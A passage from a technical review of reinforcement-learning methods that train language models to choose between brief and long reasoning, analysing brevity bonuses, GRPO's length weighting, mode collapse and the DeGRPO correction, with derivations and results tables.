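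| 0.02 | 83.1% (24.3%) | 83.4% (37.4%) | 31.3% (78.7%) | −38.6% |
| 0.05 | 83.1% (13.1%) | 82.0% (23.2%) | 31.0% (59.6%) | −53.0% |
| 0.075 | 83.2% (28.2%) | 80.2% (15.8%) | 29.2% (35.8%) | −52.4% |
| 0.1 | 82.5% (8.3%) | 78.2% (9.6%) | 26.7% (16.5%) | −64.5% |

The bonus has its clearest effect on AIME, where an additive rule is most tolerant. As δ rises from 0 to 0.1, the long share falls from nearly 100% to 16.5% and accuracy drops by eight points. On GSM8K, accuracy hardly changes after the first step. The long share moves up and down, so differences between neighbouring rows may be chance.

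A 7-billion-parameter model trained with δ at 0.05 reasoned at length on 94% of AIME problems, against 60% for the smaller model. The additive rule would predict this difference, because a stronger model has fewer problems on which both modes fail. However, Zhang and colleagues used the larger model after 150 training updates instead of 300, so it had had less time to move towards short answers.

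The most surprising results are in the first row, where the model received no bonus but still answered half of MATH-500 and 70% of GSM8K briefly. It was also more accurate on all three sets than with any positive δ. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the short mode has an inherent advantage on easy problems. The length limit probably also encouraged short answers, because training cut responses off at about 16,000 tokens and a response without an answer received no reward. The reward therefore already penalised the longest traces. AdaptThink also uses forced rollouts to sample both modes equally, which let the model learn where short answers work. A brevity bonus may therefore be less necessary than its use in these methods implies, at least when long responses can be cut off.

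The table also shows that training did not always meet the original constraint. In a true constrained optimisation, the trainer would raise λ whenever accuracy fell below that of the reference model. Zhang and colleagues kept λ fixed, which turns the constraint into a weighted penalty. At δ = 0.1, average accuracy on the three test sets ended half a point below the original. This average understates the losses on the two harder sets, because a gain of 3.5 points on GSM8K offset losses of 2.4 on MATH-500 and 2.7 on AIME. A condition on average accuracy would not rule this out, since a model can satisfy it by improving on easy questions while getting worse on hard ones.

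### Comparing the modes on the same question

Thinkless and AdaptThink attach a bonus to each response, and the model learns during training which mode does better. A trainer can also compare the modes directly, by averaging the rewards in each mode on a question and rewarding the choice of the mode with the higher average. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models*, using a method they call Hybrid Group Policy Optimization (HGPO).

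HGPO samples four responses to each question, two in each mode. A program scores the answers to questions with a definite solution. For open-ended questions, a reward model (a network trained to rate responses) does the scoring. Let $\bar R_S$ and $\bar R_L$ be the average scores in the two modes and μ a margin in favour of the short one. Every response in the winning mode gets a between-mode reward of 1, and every response in the other mode gets 0:

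$$\text{short wins if } \bar R_S + \mu > \bar R_L; \qquad \text{otherwise long wins.}$$

A separate within-mode reward goes to the best response in each mode. HGPO normalises this reward and the between-mode reward to obtain advantages. The between-mode advantage applies only to the control token, and the model learns from it which mode to choose. To learn how to write in that mode, the model uses the within-mode advantage, which applies to every token of a response.

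Jiang and colleagues set μ to 0.2 and use only two responses per mode. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, each mode's average can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The margin therefore breaks ties in favour of the short mode but never reverses a difference between the averages, unlike an allowance of 20 points in AdaptThink's rule. Any margin above 0 and below 0.5 would have the same effect.

Ties are common in such small samples, though. If the long mode is always right, the short mode wins whenever both of its answers are right, which happens more than half the time once $p_S$ exceeds 71%. If the short mode is always wrong, the long mode wins only when at least one of its two answers is right, which happens more than half the time once $p_L$ exceeds 29%. In both cases, the short mode wins more often until the long mode is about 29 points more accurate. The size of a win also makes no difference,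 since a tie on a question neither mode gets right pushes the control token towards the short mode as strongly as a clear win would. More responses per mode would bring the threshold closer to the 20 points that μ appears to set.

Jiang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Math models on 1.7 million warm-up examples, which paired mathematics, code and science questions with long reasoning and simple everyday questions with short answers. They then trained on 76,000 mathematical and general questions and compared HGPO with two simpler methods that use responses sampled in advance. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the model on the best of four responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of a better and a worse response. The average covers nine tests of mathematics, programming and open-ended answers. The last column, Hybrid Accuracy, is the share of MATH-500 problems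 on which the model used the better mode. They sampled responses in both modes to determine which scored better, and near-ties went to the shorter response.

| Model size | Training after warm-up | Average score | Hybrid Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | None | 42.5 | 41.4% |
| 1.5 billion | Rejection sampling | 38.3 | 48.1% |
| 1.5 billion | DPO | 41.5 | 45.8% |
| 1.5 billion | HGPO | 45.3 | 54.4% |
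| 7 billion | None | 56.4 | 34.2% |
| 7 billion | Rejection sampling | 56.6 | 49.7% |
| 7 billion | DPO | 58.9 | 37.1% |
| 7 billion | HGPO | 63.1 | 71.9% |

Choosing at random would score 50% in the last column. The larger model learned to choose much better than that, but the smaller one only slightly better. Part of even the larger model's result is to be expected, because Hybrid Accuracy applies nearly the same comparison that HGPO rewards. The 7-billion-parameter model scored low after the warm-up because it had seen mathematics only with long reasoning, so it reasoned at length on MATH-500 problems of every difficulty level.

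The higher average scores are weaker evidence about the choice of mode. On MATH-500 the 7-billion-parameter model improved by only 0.2 points over the warm-up, while its scores on two tests of open-ended answers rose by 11 and 12 points. The reward model rated the quality of such answers during training, which could raise these scores even if the model's choices of mode stayed the same. The main results also don't show how many tokens the model used to reach each score.

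With the same margin, the share of long answers on MATH-500 fell during training for the 7-billion-parameter model and rose for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. A comparison between modes should produce this difference, because the smaller model's short answers fail more often. Raising μ shifted the balance towards short answers, and Jiang and colleagues suggest a high value where speed matters and a low one where quality does.

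### A preference that only breaks ties

Deng, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *HiPO*, use a much smaller preference. Their model first writes a short justification of its choice, then a marker that turns reasoning on or off, and then the response. Each of the 16 responses to a question earns 1 for a right answer and 0.2 for the right format. Let $\bar r_S$ and $\bar r_L$ be the average rewards in the two modes. If the short mode is behind by no more than a fraction ω of $\bar r_L$, or level, the trainer raises its average:

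$$\text{if } 0 \le \bar r_L - \bar r_S \le \omega\, \bar r_L, \text{ replace } \bar r_S \text{ with } \bar r_S + \omega\, \bar r_L .$$

Deng and colleagues call this bias adjustment and set ω to 0.01. It is proportional, like the Thinkless rule, but it allows a loss of 1%, while Thinkless with γ at 0.5 allows 25%. With 16 responses, all in the right format, the adjustment acts only when the two modes have equal success rates. Unequal rates differ by at least 1/63, or about 0.016, which happens when seven responses use one mode and nine the other, and the largest possible adjustment is 0.01 × 1.2 = 0.012.

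The trainer then computes separate advantages for the choice and the answer. For the tokens that justify and announce the choice in response $i$, written in mode $m$, the advantage is

$$A_i^{\text{choice}} = \frac{(\bar r_m - \bar r) + 0.3\,(r_i - \bar r)}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the whole group and σ its standard deviation. The first term measures how much better the chosen mode did than the group. The second ties the choice to the result of this particular response. For the tokens of the answer, the advantage compares the response only with others in the same mode:

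$$A_i^{\text{answer}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r_m}{\sigma_m}.$$

Unlike HGPO, this method preserves the size of the difference between the modes, so a mode that wins by a wide margin is reinforced more strongly than one that wins narrowly. The standard deviation rescales this reinforcement for each question.

Deng and colleagues tested HiPO with Qwen3-8B on seven sets covering mathematics, programming and science.

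| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | Long share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up with long answers only | 73.8% | 12,667 | 100% |
| Warm-up with both modes | 76.8% | 11,304 | 78% |
| Warm-up with both modes, then GRPO | 77.0% | 11,049 | 79% |
| AdaptThink | 73.8% | 10,327 | 64% |
| AutoThink | 74.3% | 10,240 | 67% |
| HiPO | 78.4% | 8,842 | 63% |

The warm-up accounts for 3 of the 4.6 accuracy points that HiPO gained over the model that always reasoned. The warm-up already favoured brevity, because Deng and colleagues labelled a question for the short mode whenever the two modes had similar success rates, and kept the shortest correct response in the chosen mode. Training with standard GRPO after the warm-up changed almost nothing, whereas training with HiPO's reward raised accuracy by 1.6 points over the warm-up and cut tokens by 22%.

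That saving came from reasoning at length on fewer problems and from writing less when the model did reason at length. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the share of problems with long reasoning fell from 54% to 12% and the average response from 2,272 tokens to 776, while accuracy rose by almost two points. On AIME 2024 the model still reasoned at length on 98% of problems, but its responses became 17% shorter. AdaptThink reasoned at length almost as often as HiPO overall but used 1,500 more tokens, so much of HiPO's lead must come from how it writes and which questions it answers briefly. The comparison probably understates AdaptThink, because Deng and colleagues reran it themselves and got a poor result compared with the gain of over two points that Zhang and colleagues reported on different models.

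Tests with parts of the method removed give better evidence about the reward. Without the term that compares the chosen mode with the group, responses were 20% longer on AIME 2024 and 7% longer on LiveCodeBench, a harder programming set. When Deng and colleagues normalised the answers across both modes together, responses were 21% and 18% longer. They also found that the model answered briefly too rarely when ω was 0 and too often when ω was above 0.01. If the adjustment at 0.01 only breaks ties, preferring the short mode when both modes were equally accurate was enough to improve on having no preference.

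### Who sets the exchange rate

Fang and colleagues say the choice of mode should depend on three things: the difficulty of the question, the ability of the model, and how much accuracy the user will give up for speed. The rewards above can reflect the first two through $p_S$ and $p_L$. The bonus or margin represents the third, and the trainer sets it before any user asks a question. Changing it requires training the model again, as Fang and colleagues did when they resumed with a smaller γ.

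The choice is also hard to make well because the size of these bonuses isn't tied to the number of tokens saved. On GSM8K, the short mode of the warmed-up Thinkless model saved 1,922 tokens per question. With γ at 0.5 and a long-mode accuracy of 82.5%, the rule would favor the short mode even if its accuracy were up to 20.6 points lower, a loss of almost 11 points per thousand tokens saved. On AIME, the short mode saved 14,708 tokens, but the rule would allow a loss of only 7.7 points, or about half a point per thousand. The same γ therefore allows about 20 times as much accuracy loss per token saved on grade-school problems as on competition problems. AdaptThink's fixed allowance, applied to the same figures, gives a ratio of about eight.

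A trainer might defend this difference, on the ground that a correct answer to a hard problem is worth more. But someone who pays per token would probably want one price throughout. *e1* (2025) starts from such a price. It takes the value of a response to be $R - \lambda T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and λ is now the cost of each one. If the two modes use $T_S$ and $T_L$ tokens on average, the short mode wins when

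$$p_S > p_L - \lambda\,(T_L - T_S).$$

Here the acceptable loss grows with the number of tokens saved, so it would be largest on problems with the longest traces. Kassenaar and colleagues use a fixed reward scheme that makes a similar connection in its briefest mode. A correct answer in that mode earns 1.30 if it is almost empty but only 0.80 at 3,000 tokens, where a correct answer in the long mode would earn 1. A wrong answer earns 0.

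The objection to a fixed bonus is that it builds the trainer's judgement into the model and applies it to everyone. A student checking homework and an engineer checking a bridge may ask the same question, but the consequences of a wrong answer would be very different. Choosing whether a wrong answer earns 0 or −1 is part of the same judgement, since it changes the bar as much as halving the bonus does. Experiments with larger bonuses suggest that misjudging their size can do serious harm. *When2Think* (2026) reports that raising a separate bonus for short answers did not clearly improve the balance between accuracy and tokens and tended to lower accuracy. Its final design gives a bonus to correct answers in both modes, using the same coefficient for each.

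A bonus that adjusts to the model's behaviour still depends on the trainer's judgement. *PaceReasoner* (2026) trains a model without known solutions by rewarding short answers that agree with the consensus of the long ones. It adds a bonus for short responses that is positive while they make up less than half of the batch and negative once they exceed half. This should help keep both modes in use, but the trainer chooses the threshold of one half, as with γ. If short answers were good enough for 80% of the training questions, the bonus would discourage many of them.

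Comparing the modes directly also requires someone to choose a margin, which sets how much accuracy a short answer may lose. Few users would object to a short answer that is just as likely to be right, and HiPO's adjustment comes close to favoring short answers only in that case. But whether it is acceptable to let accuracy fall by 25 points on questions the model answers reliably depends on what the answer is for.

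One remedy is to let the user set the trade-off between correctness and length after training. *e1* trains a model to answer with fewer than $r$ times the average number of tokens in correct solutions to the same problem, and the user chooses $r$ with each request. *Re-FORC* (2025) leaves the model unchanged and adds a predictor that estimates how much further reasoning would improve the expected reward. The user sets a penalty for computation, and the system weighs the predicted gain against it. The predictions improve as the reasoning trace grows and are least accurate at the start of the response, when a model that uses a control token has to choose how to respond.

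## Why training can collapse to short answers: the weight on one token

A reward can favour the right mode on every question and still fail to teach the model to choose it. The reward affects the control token only through the training loss, which also determines how much each token of each response counts. Fang and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained their warmed-up model with ordinary GRPO.

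The model started close to an even split between the modes, but within 120 updates fewer than ten of the 1,024 rollouts in an update were long. The problems came from DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. At 128 problems per update, the model had seen at most 15,360 of them by then, so it nearly stopped using the long mode before it had tried most of the training set. It also answered briefly regardless of difficulty. On AIME, the warmed-up model had been almost four times as accurate in the long mode, so a model learning from its rewards had good reason to keep using that mode for hard problems.

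### One token among thousands

Fang and colleagues blame the way GRPO adds up the loss. For rollout $i$, with one control token followed by $T_i$ other tokens, the quantity that training tries to increase is

$$\frac{1}{T_i+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T_i} L_{i,t}.$$

The control token is at $t=0$. Each $L_{i,t}$ is the rollout's advantage multiplied by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, with a limit on the ratio's effect. Length weighting divides the sum by $T_i+1$ to average it over the response, so each token counts for less in a longer response.

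Fang and colleagues point out that a rollout has only one control token but hundreds or thousands of other tokens. All of them share the same advantage, so nearly the whole update goes into the answer and very little into the choice of mode. Length weighting also gives the control token less weight in the long mode than in the short one. Its weight is about 1/700 in a response of 700 tokens, but only 1/6,000 in a response of 6,000. They conclude that the model learns to use the long token too slowly, and that updates in favour of the short token dominate until the model stops using the long mode.

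The facts about the loss are right, but the conclusion needs more support. A small weight on the control token slows every change in the choice of mode, including a change for the worse, so it can't explain why the model stopped giving long answers so quickly. The lower weight on long responses shrinks both the increase in the long token's probability after a right long answer and the decrease after a wrong one. Short responses also affect the long token. The two control tokens share nearly all the probability at the start of a response, so a failed short answer makes the long token more likely.

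### Speed and direction

A short derivation, which is not in the Thinkless paper, can show whether length weighting favours one mode. The numerical examples that follow are also new, and their figures are invented unless a source is named.

Take one question, and let $p$ be the probability of the long token. The network first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Let $z$ be the long token's logit. A small increase in $z$ raises the log-probability of the long token at a rate of $1-p$ and lowers that of the short token at a rate of $p$. If the control token has weight $w_L$ in a long rollout and $w_S$ in a short one, a rollout with advantage $A$ pushes $z$ by

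$$w_L\,(1-p)\,A \ \text{ if it is long,} \qquad -\,w_S\,p\,A \ \text{ if it is short.}$$

Now let $D$ be the reward gap, meaning the expected reward in the long mode minus the expected reward in the short mode. The advantage compares each rollout with the average over both modes, so a long rollout has an average advantage of $(1-p)D$ and a short one has $-pD$. Long rollouts occur with probability $p$ and short ones with probability $1-p$. If length depends only on the mode, the expected push on $z$ is

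$$p\,w_L(1-p)^2 D + (1-p)\,w_S\,p^2 D \;=\; p(1-p)\,D\,\bigl[(1-p)\,w_L + p\,w_S\bigr].$$

The mean of a group of eight rollouts includes each rollout's own reward, which only multiplies the result by 7/8.

Everything in this expression except $D$ is positive, so $D$ alone determines whether the long share rises or falls. If the long mode earns more reward on a question, the long share rises from any starting point, however small $w_L$ is. When right and wrong answers in the same mode have the same length, length weighting changes only how fast the share moves.

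It changes the speed a great deal. With long responses of 6,000 tokens and short ones of 700, the bracket is 0.00137 at $p = 0.95$ and 0.00023 at $p = 0.05$. For a reward gap of the same size, the model therefore moves away from almost all long answers about six times as fast as it moves away from almost all short ones. This happens because the rarer mode supplies most of the push, and short rollouts, which are rare at $p = 0.95$, have a larger weight than long rollouts, which are rare at $p = 0.05$.

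This asymmetry would make it hard to recover from a collapse to short answers, but it is not enough to explain a rapid collapse. A model that starts from an even split would shift to long answers faster than to short ones. With reward gaps of equal size and small updates, moving from 50% to 5% long answers takes almost four times as many updates as moving from 50% to 95%, because the updates shrink as short answers become more common.

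### When wrong answers are longer than right ones

The result changes if wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. Suppose the long mode is right 80% of the time, using 5,000 tokens when right and 15,000 when wrong. The short mode is right 60% of the time, using 500 tokens when right and 1,000 when wrong. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, there is no brevity bonus, and the model uses each mode half the time.

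The expected reward is 0.6 in the long mode and 0.2 in the short mode, which gives an overall mean of 0.4. A right answer then has an advantage of 0.6 and a wrong one −1.4. If every control token had the same weight, the average advantage would be 0.2 for the long mode and −0.2 for the short mode, and training would correctly move towards long answers. After dividing each advantage by the length of the response, the averages are

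$$\text{long: } \frac{0.8\times 0.6}{5{,}000}-\frac{0.2\times 1.4}{15{,}000}\approx 0.000077,$$

$$\text{short: } \frac{0.6\times 0.6}{500}-\frac{0.4\times 1.4}{1{,}000}= 0.00016.$$

Both averages are now positive, and the average for short answers is twice as large. The push on the long token's logit is $p(1-p)$ times the difference, or about −0.00002. Training therefore moves towards the short mode, even though short answers are right 20 percentage points less often. Before the division, the short mode's errors outweigh its successes, but each error is spread over twice as many tokens, so it counts half as much at the control token.

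The same effect appears in a group that contains only short answers. With equal weights, the pushes on the control token in such a group cancel exactly. Suppose five of the eight answers are right and three are wrong. The mean reward is 0.25, so the right answers have a total advantage of 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 and the wrong ones −3.75. With length weighting, the net push on the short token is

$$\frac{3.75}{500}-\frac{3.75}{1{,}000}=0.00375.$$

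Length weighting makes both modes self-reinforcing, the short mode more so. When every answer in a group is short, the short token becomes more likely just because the model used it. The same happens to the long token when every answer is long, but the effect is weaker. With six right answers and two wrong, the net push is 0.003 in an all-short group and 0.0004 in an all-long one.

In this example, training pushes the model towards all long answers if more than about 64% of its answers are long at the start, and towards all short answers if fewer are. The warm-up leaves an even split, so the model moves towards all short answers. Fang and colleagues describe collapse as an excessive preference for either long or short outputs, and a tipping point like this could produce both.

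### How much longer wrong answers are

The example depends on its assumptions about length, and the evidence for them is mixed. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, found that reasoning models generally wrote more tokens when their answers were wrong, whatever their size or developer. In *MolecularIQ* (2026), a test of reasoning about molecules, the ten best models wrote much longer responses to problems they always failed than to problems they always solved. But *KAIO* (2025), a set of hard Korean questions, found no detectable difference for most models, and two wrote more when they were right. GPT-5 averaged 8,807 tokens for right answers and 5,532 for wrong ones, while Qwen3-32B averaged 10,931 and 6,570. If a model writes more when it is right, length weighting would lower the probability of whichever mode it was using exclusively.

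These comparisons pool answers to different questions, whereas the calculation compares right and wrong answers to the same question in the same mode. Hard questions cause both errors and long traces, so a model can show the pattern in *Medmarks* even if its wrong answers to any given question are no longer than its right ones. The length limit in training does make wrong answers to the same question longer than right ones, at least in the long mode. Fang and colleagues allowed 24,000 tokens of context, and the longest responses, those that reach the limit, usually contain no final answer to score.

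The most useful figures for short answers come from *R$^2$PO* (2026), which measured a model after 100 GRPO updates. On 100 problems from GSM8K, its right answers averaged 212 tokens and its wrong ones 295, or 39% more. This is much less than the doubling assumed above, so the table shows the push on the long token's logit, in millionths, for both ratios. In the last column, every control token has a weight of 1/1,000 regardless of length. Positive numbers move the model towards the long mode, the better one in this example.

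| Long share | Length weighting, wrong short answers 100% longer | Length weighting, wrong short answers 39% longer | Equal weight of 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −16 | −6 | +19 |
| 25% | −42 | 0 | +75 |
| 50% | −21 | +40 | +100 |
| 75% | +11 | +60 | +75 |
| 95% | +8 | +21 | +19 |

With the smaller difference in length, the tipping point falls from 64% to about 25%, so a model that starts from an even split moves in the right direction. Longer wrong answers would then cause a collapse only if something else had already reduced the share of long answers.

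With the default Thinkless brevity bonus of 0.5, both modes in the example have an expected reward of 0.2, so the reward alone favours neither. Length weighting still favours short answers. The average weighted advantage is 0.00003 for long answers and 0.00048 for short ones, or 0.00027 for short ones with the smaller difference in length. These values do not depend on the long share, so there is no tipping point and the model moves towards short answers from any starting share. When the bonus makes the expected rewards equal, as it does here, even a modest difference in length between right and wrong answers determines which mode the model moves towards.

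The calculation leaves out real training's limit on how much a change in a token's probability can count in one update, and its penalty for drifting from the reference copy. It also leaves out updates from the other tokens, which change many of the same parameters that produce the control token.

### Easy questions count for more than hard ones

Length weighting can also cause a collapse across questions, even if right and wrong answers to the same question are equally long. After the warm-up, the model chooses between the modes in nearly the same way on every question. Until it learns to tell questions apart, an update on one question also changes the choice on others. Easy questions get shorter responses in both modes, and shorter responses have more weight, so easy questions have more influence on this shared choice.

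The warm-up results from the largest training set give an idea of the size of this effect. With a brevity bonus of 0.5, the reward gap is −0.40 on GSM8K, where short answers do better, and +0.30 on AIME, where long ones do. If every control token had the same weight, a GSM8K problem would push the choice towards short answers about 1.3 times as hard as an AIME problem pushed it towards long ones. But the warmed-up model wrote far fewer tokens on GSM8K than on AIME in both modes. With length weighting and an even split between the modes, its average lengths give

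$$\text{GSM8K: } 0.25\times(-0.40)\times\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{1}{2{,}363}+\tfrac{1}{441}\right)\approx -0.000135,$$

$$\text{AIME: } 0.25\times 0.30\times\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{1}{18{,}685}+\tfrac{1}{3{,}977}\right)\approx +0.000011.$$

One grade-school problem now has as much influence as 12 competition problems. The training set is not a mixture of these two tests, so the ratio is only an illustration. But this mechanism fits the collapse better than slow learning of the long token does, because it explains why the model gave up long answers on hard problems too. The easy problems pushed the model toward short answers on every problem before it had learned to tell easy ones from hard ones.

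Other experiments support some role for length. In *AdaThinking-E*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) saw GRPO collapse to short answers on questions about documents, and they too attributed this to the reward being divided over more tokens. Xu and colleagues got more short answers when they strengthened the length weighting.

A model can also collapse without length weighting. Before they trained on mathematics, Kassenaar and colleagues tried a two-mode model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In every configuration, the model stopped using one mode within 30 to 50 updates. It always chose the long mode when short answers earned no extra reward, and always chose the short mode when the extra reward was too large. Responses in both modes averaged about 1,000 tokens, so dividing by length could hardly have favoured either. The formula predicts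 this collapse when the reward gap has the same sign on every question. Kassenaar and colleagues explain that a longer attempt almost never solved a puzzle that a shorter one did not. The Thinkless case is different because its problems vary widely in difficulty and some need the long mode.

### Why the loss divides by length at all

Length weighting was a known problem before Thinkless. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, derived the update that increases the expected reward. Write $R$ for the reward, $A$ for the advantage and $y_t$ for the token at position $t$. The direction of steepest increase is

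$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[A\sum_{t}\nabla \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr].$$

The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The derivation does not divide this sum by the number of tokens, but GRPO does, which gives short correct answers larger updates and long wrong answers smaller penalties. The model therefore learns to write shorter answers when it is correct and longer ones when it is wrong.

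Division by length predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues found it in all five open implementations of the older Proximal Policy Optimization method that they examined, although the method's published formula does not include it. One of the five was verl, the software that Fang and colleagues later used. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every training sequence has the same length, so dividing by it does not change the sequences' relative weights.

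They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which replaces the response length with a constant. Under GRPO, responses kept growing even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO, this growth stopped, and wrong answers on the test sets were much shorter. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in length weighting. If that change was responsible, length weighting would make wrong answers longer and so help create the condition under which it distorts the choice of mode.

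*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect in GRPO minor, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance in each update. This is reasonable for ordinary training, where responses to a question are often similar in length. But the advantages in a group add up to zero only before they are divided by response length. A model with two modes writes some responses many times longer than others, and the remaining imbalance acts on a single token that determines the rest of the response.

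Fang and colleagues followed this work in leaving out the standard deviation. They still divided by length for the answer and changed this only for the control token.

### A fixed weight for the control token

Their method is called Decoupled Group Relative Policy Optimization (DeGRPO). It takes the control token out of the average and gives it a constant weight, α (alpha). For a group of $G$ rollouts, training maximises the expected value of

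$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Bigl(\alpha\,L_{i,0}+\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}L_{i,t}-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\Bigr).$$

The first term trains the choice of mode and the second trains the answer. The last term is GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, where $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures the distance and β sets the penalty's strength. Fang and colleagues set α to 1/1,000.

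With this loss, $w_L$ and $w_S$ both equal α, and the expected push on the long token's logit becomes

$$\alpha\,p(1-p)\,D.$$

Apart from the factor α, this is the rate at which the expected reward changes with the logit. The control token therefore moves in the direction that increases the reward on that question, even if wrong answers are longer than right ones. A group that uses only one mode no longer reinforces its own control token, because its advantages sum to zero and have equal weight. Easy questions also lose the extra influence their short responses gave them. In the earlier comparison, the push from a GSM8K problem falls from 12 times that of an AIME problem to 1.3 times.

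In practice, DeGRPO mostly strengthens the updates from long responses. On MATH-500, the warmed-up model's short answers averaged 989 tokens, so ordinary GRPO already gave their control token a weight of about 1/990, almost the same as DeGRPO's 1/1,000. The long answers averaged 6,209 tokens, so DeGRPO raises the weight on their control token about sixfold. On AIME, it raises that weight almost 19-fold.

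It also does little about the first half of Fang and colleagues' explanation, that thousands of other tokens outweigh the one control token. With α at 1/1,000, the control token still counts for only a thousandth as much as the rest of the response combined, yet the model kept both modes. This suggests that the collapse came from the unequal weights on long and short responses, and that the control token's small overall weight did no harm.

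Other ways of removing length weighting would also give the control token the same weight in short and long responses. Dr. GRPO divides every response by the same constant, and Kassenaar and colleagues divide by the total number of tokens in the group. But both methods also apply the change to the answer, so a response of 6,000 tokens contributes over eight times as many equally weighted terms as one of 700. DeGRPO still averages over the answer, which keeps long traces from dominating that part of the update. Fang and colleagues compared DeGRPO with ordinary GRPO, so it is unclear whether one of the simpler corrections would have worked as well.

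### Why long answers first rise and then fall

Under DeGRPO, the model first chose the long mode more and more often, then returned to short answers on many problems. Fang and colleagues call this a U-shaped learning curve because the share of short answers falls and then rises. They report that their released code reproduces this curve.

The sign of the reward gap explains both halves of the curve. If the long mode gets a question right 80% of the time and the brevity bonus is 0.5, the long mode's expected reward is 0.2. When the short mode is right 50% of the time, its expected reward is 0, so the long share rises. The long share stops rising when the short mode reaches 60%, where the two expected rewards are equal. At 70%, the short mode's expected reward is 0.4, and the long share falls as fast as it rose at 50%.

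Fang and colleagues give two reasons why short answers become more accurate. Training improves the answers themselves, and the model learns to use the short mode for easier questions. Better short answers can reverse the reward gap on a particular question, as in the example. Sorting questions by difficulty raises the short mode's average accuracy without changing the gap on any question, but it can still bend the overall curve. The model may at first shift towards long answers on everything because they earn more reward on average, then return to short answers on the easy questions once it can recognise them. The overall curve would look much the same in either case.

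Sorting also lowers the accuracy of the long mode in the second half of training, which could be mistaken for a loss of ability. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the long mode solves 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Its average is 70%. If the model moves all the easy problems to the short mode, the average for long answers drops to 45%, although the model reasons as well as before. Kassenaar and colleagues saw a similar change in their three-mode model. The long mode was the most accurate at the start, but both of the briefer modes had overtaken it after about 50 updates.

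AIME partly shows whether training made the Thinkless model worse at long reasoning, because the finished model used the long mode on every problem there, so sorting could not affect the result. It scored 27.3%, against 30.7% for the long mode after the warm-up. That is a difference of one problem in 30, which is not a clear sign that long reasoning got worse. Its traces did become much shorter, falling from an average of 18,685 tokens to 7,099.

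Fang and colleagues attribute this compression to the algorithm favoring short, correct answers. But within the long mode, the reward is no higher for a shorter correct answer. The compression probably comes from the length weighting that DeGRPO keeps for the answer, which gives a shorter correct trace a larger update per token. The context limit adds to the effect by cutting off the longest traces before they reach an answer. If the weighting is responsible, the same division by length that harmed the choice of mode may have helped save tokens within the long mode.

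### Choosing too early

The value of α sets how fast the choice of mode changes relative to the quality of the answers. Fang and colleagues compared 0.001 with 0.5, which makes the control token count half as much as the rest of the response. With the larger value, the model started answering some problems briefly and correctly in every rollout earlier in training.

Learning which mode to choose faster is not necessarily better, because the short mode is still improving. Suppose the long mode answers a question correctly 90% of the time and the short mode 50%. With a brevity bonus of 0.5, the short mode must be right more than 67.5% of the time to earn more reward on average. It might reach 75% after a few hundred updates, but if α is large, the model may already be choosing the long mode 99% of the time by then. Only about 8% of groups of eight would include a short answer, so the model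 would rarely practise short answers on this question or be rewarded for them once they were good enough.

Fang and colleagues write that, in the extreme case, the method becomes a simple binary classifier based on initial accuracy. It would sort questions by how well the short mode could answer them when training began, so some that the model could have learned to answer briefly would stay in the long mode. With a small α, the answers have time to improve before the choice of mode becomes nearly fixed. Xu and colleagues likewise found that when the weight on the control token was too large, the model assigned solvable questions to the long mode too early.

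How much this reduces accuracy or efficiency in Thinkless is less certain, because the paper compares the two values of α during training and gives no final test scores for them. The best value also depends on the rest of the set-up. A larger α could work for a model whose short answers improve quickly, and choosing early might do little harm if the model already writes good short answers. In their notes to the code, Fang and colleagues list α as a setting to tune, with a default of 0.001, and warn that a higher value makes the choice of mode converge rapidly.

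## When the brevity bonus punishes correct long reasoning

Giving the control token the same weight in every response removes only the bias that comes from length. Training can also collapse because of how it turns rewards into advantages, and this problem is worst on questions the model always gets right.

Take a group of eight rollouts, all correct, of which $k$ are short. Under the Thinkless reward, each short answer earns 1 and each long one earns $1-\gamma$, where γ is the brevity bonus. The mean reward is $1-\gamma(8-k)/8$, so each long answer has an advantage of $-\gamma k/8$. The original version of GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which here is $\gamma\sqrt{k(8-k)}/8$. The bonus cancels:

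$$A_{\text{long}} = \frac{-\gamma k/8}{\gamma\sqrt{k(8-k)}/8} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{8-k}}.$$

The table gives the advantage of each correct long answer.

| Short answers in the group | Divided, any bonus | Undivided, γ = 0.5 | Undivided, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | −0.38 | −0.06 | −0.001 |
| 4 of 8 | −1.00 | −0.25 | −0.005 |
| 7 of 8 | −2.65 | −0.44 | −0.009 |

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a bonus of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.5. The only exception comes from a small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that GRPO behaves more like the version without the division as this constant grows, so a bonus would have to be about as small as the constant to keep its intended size.

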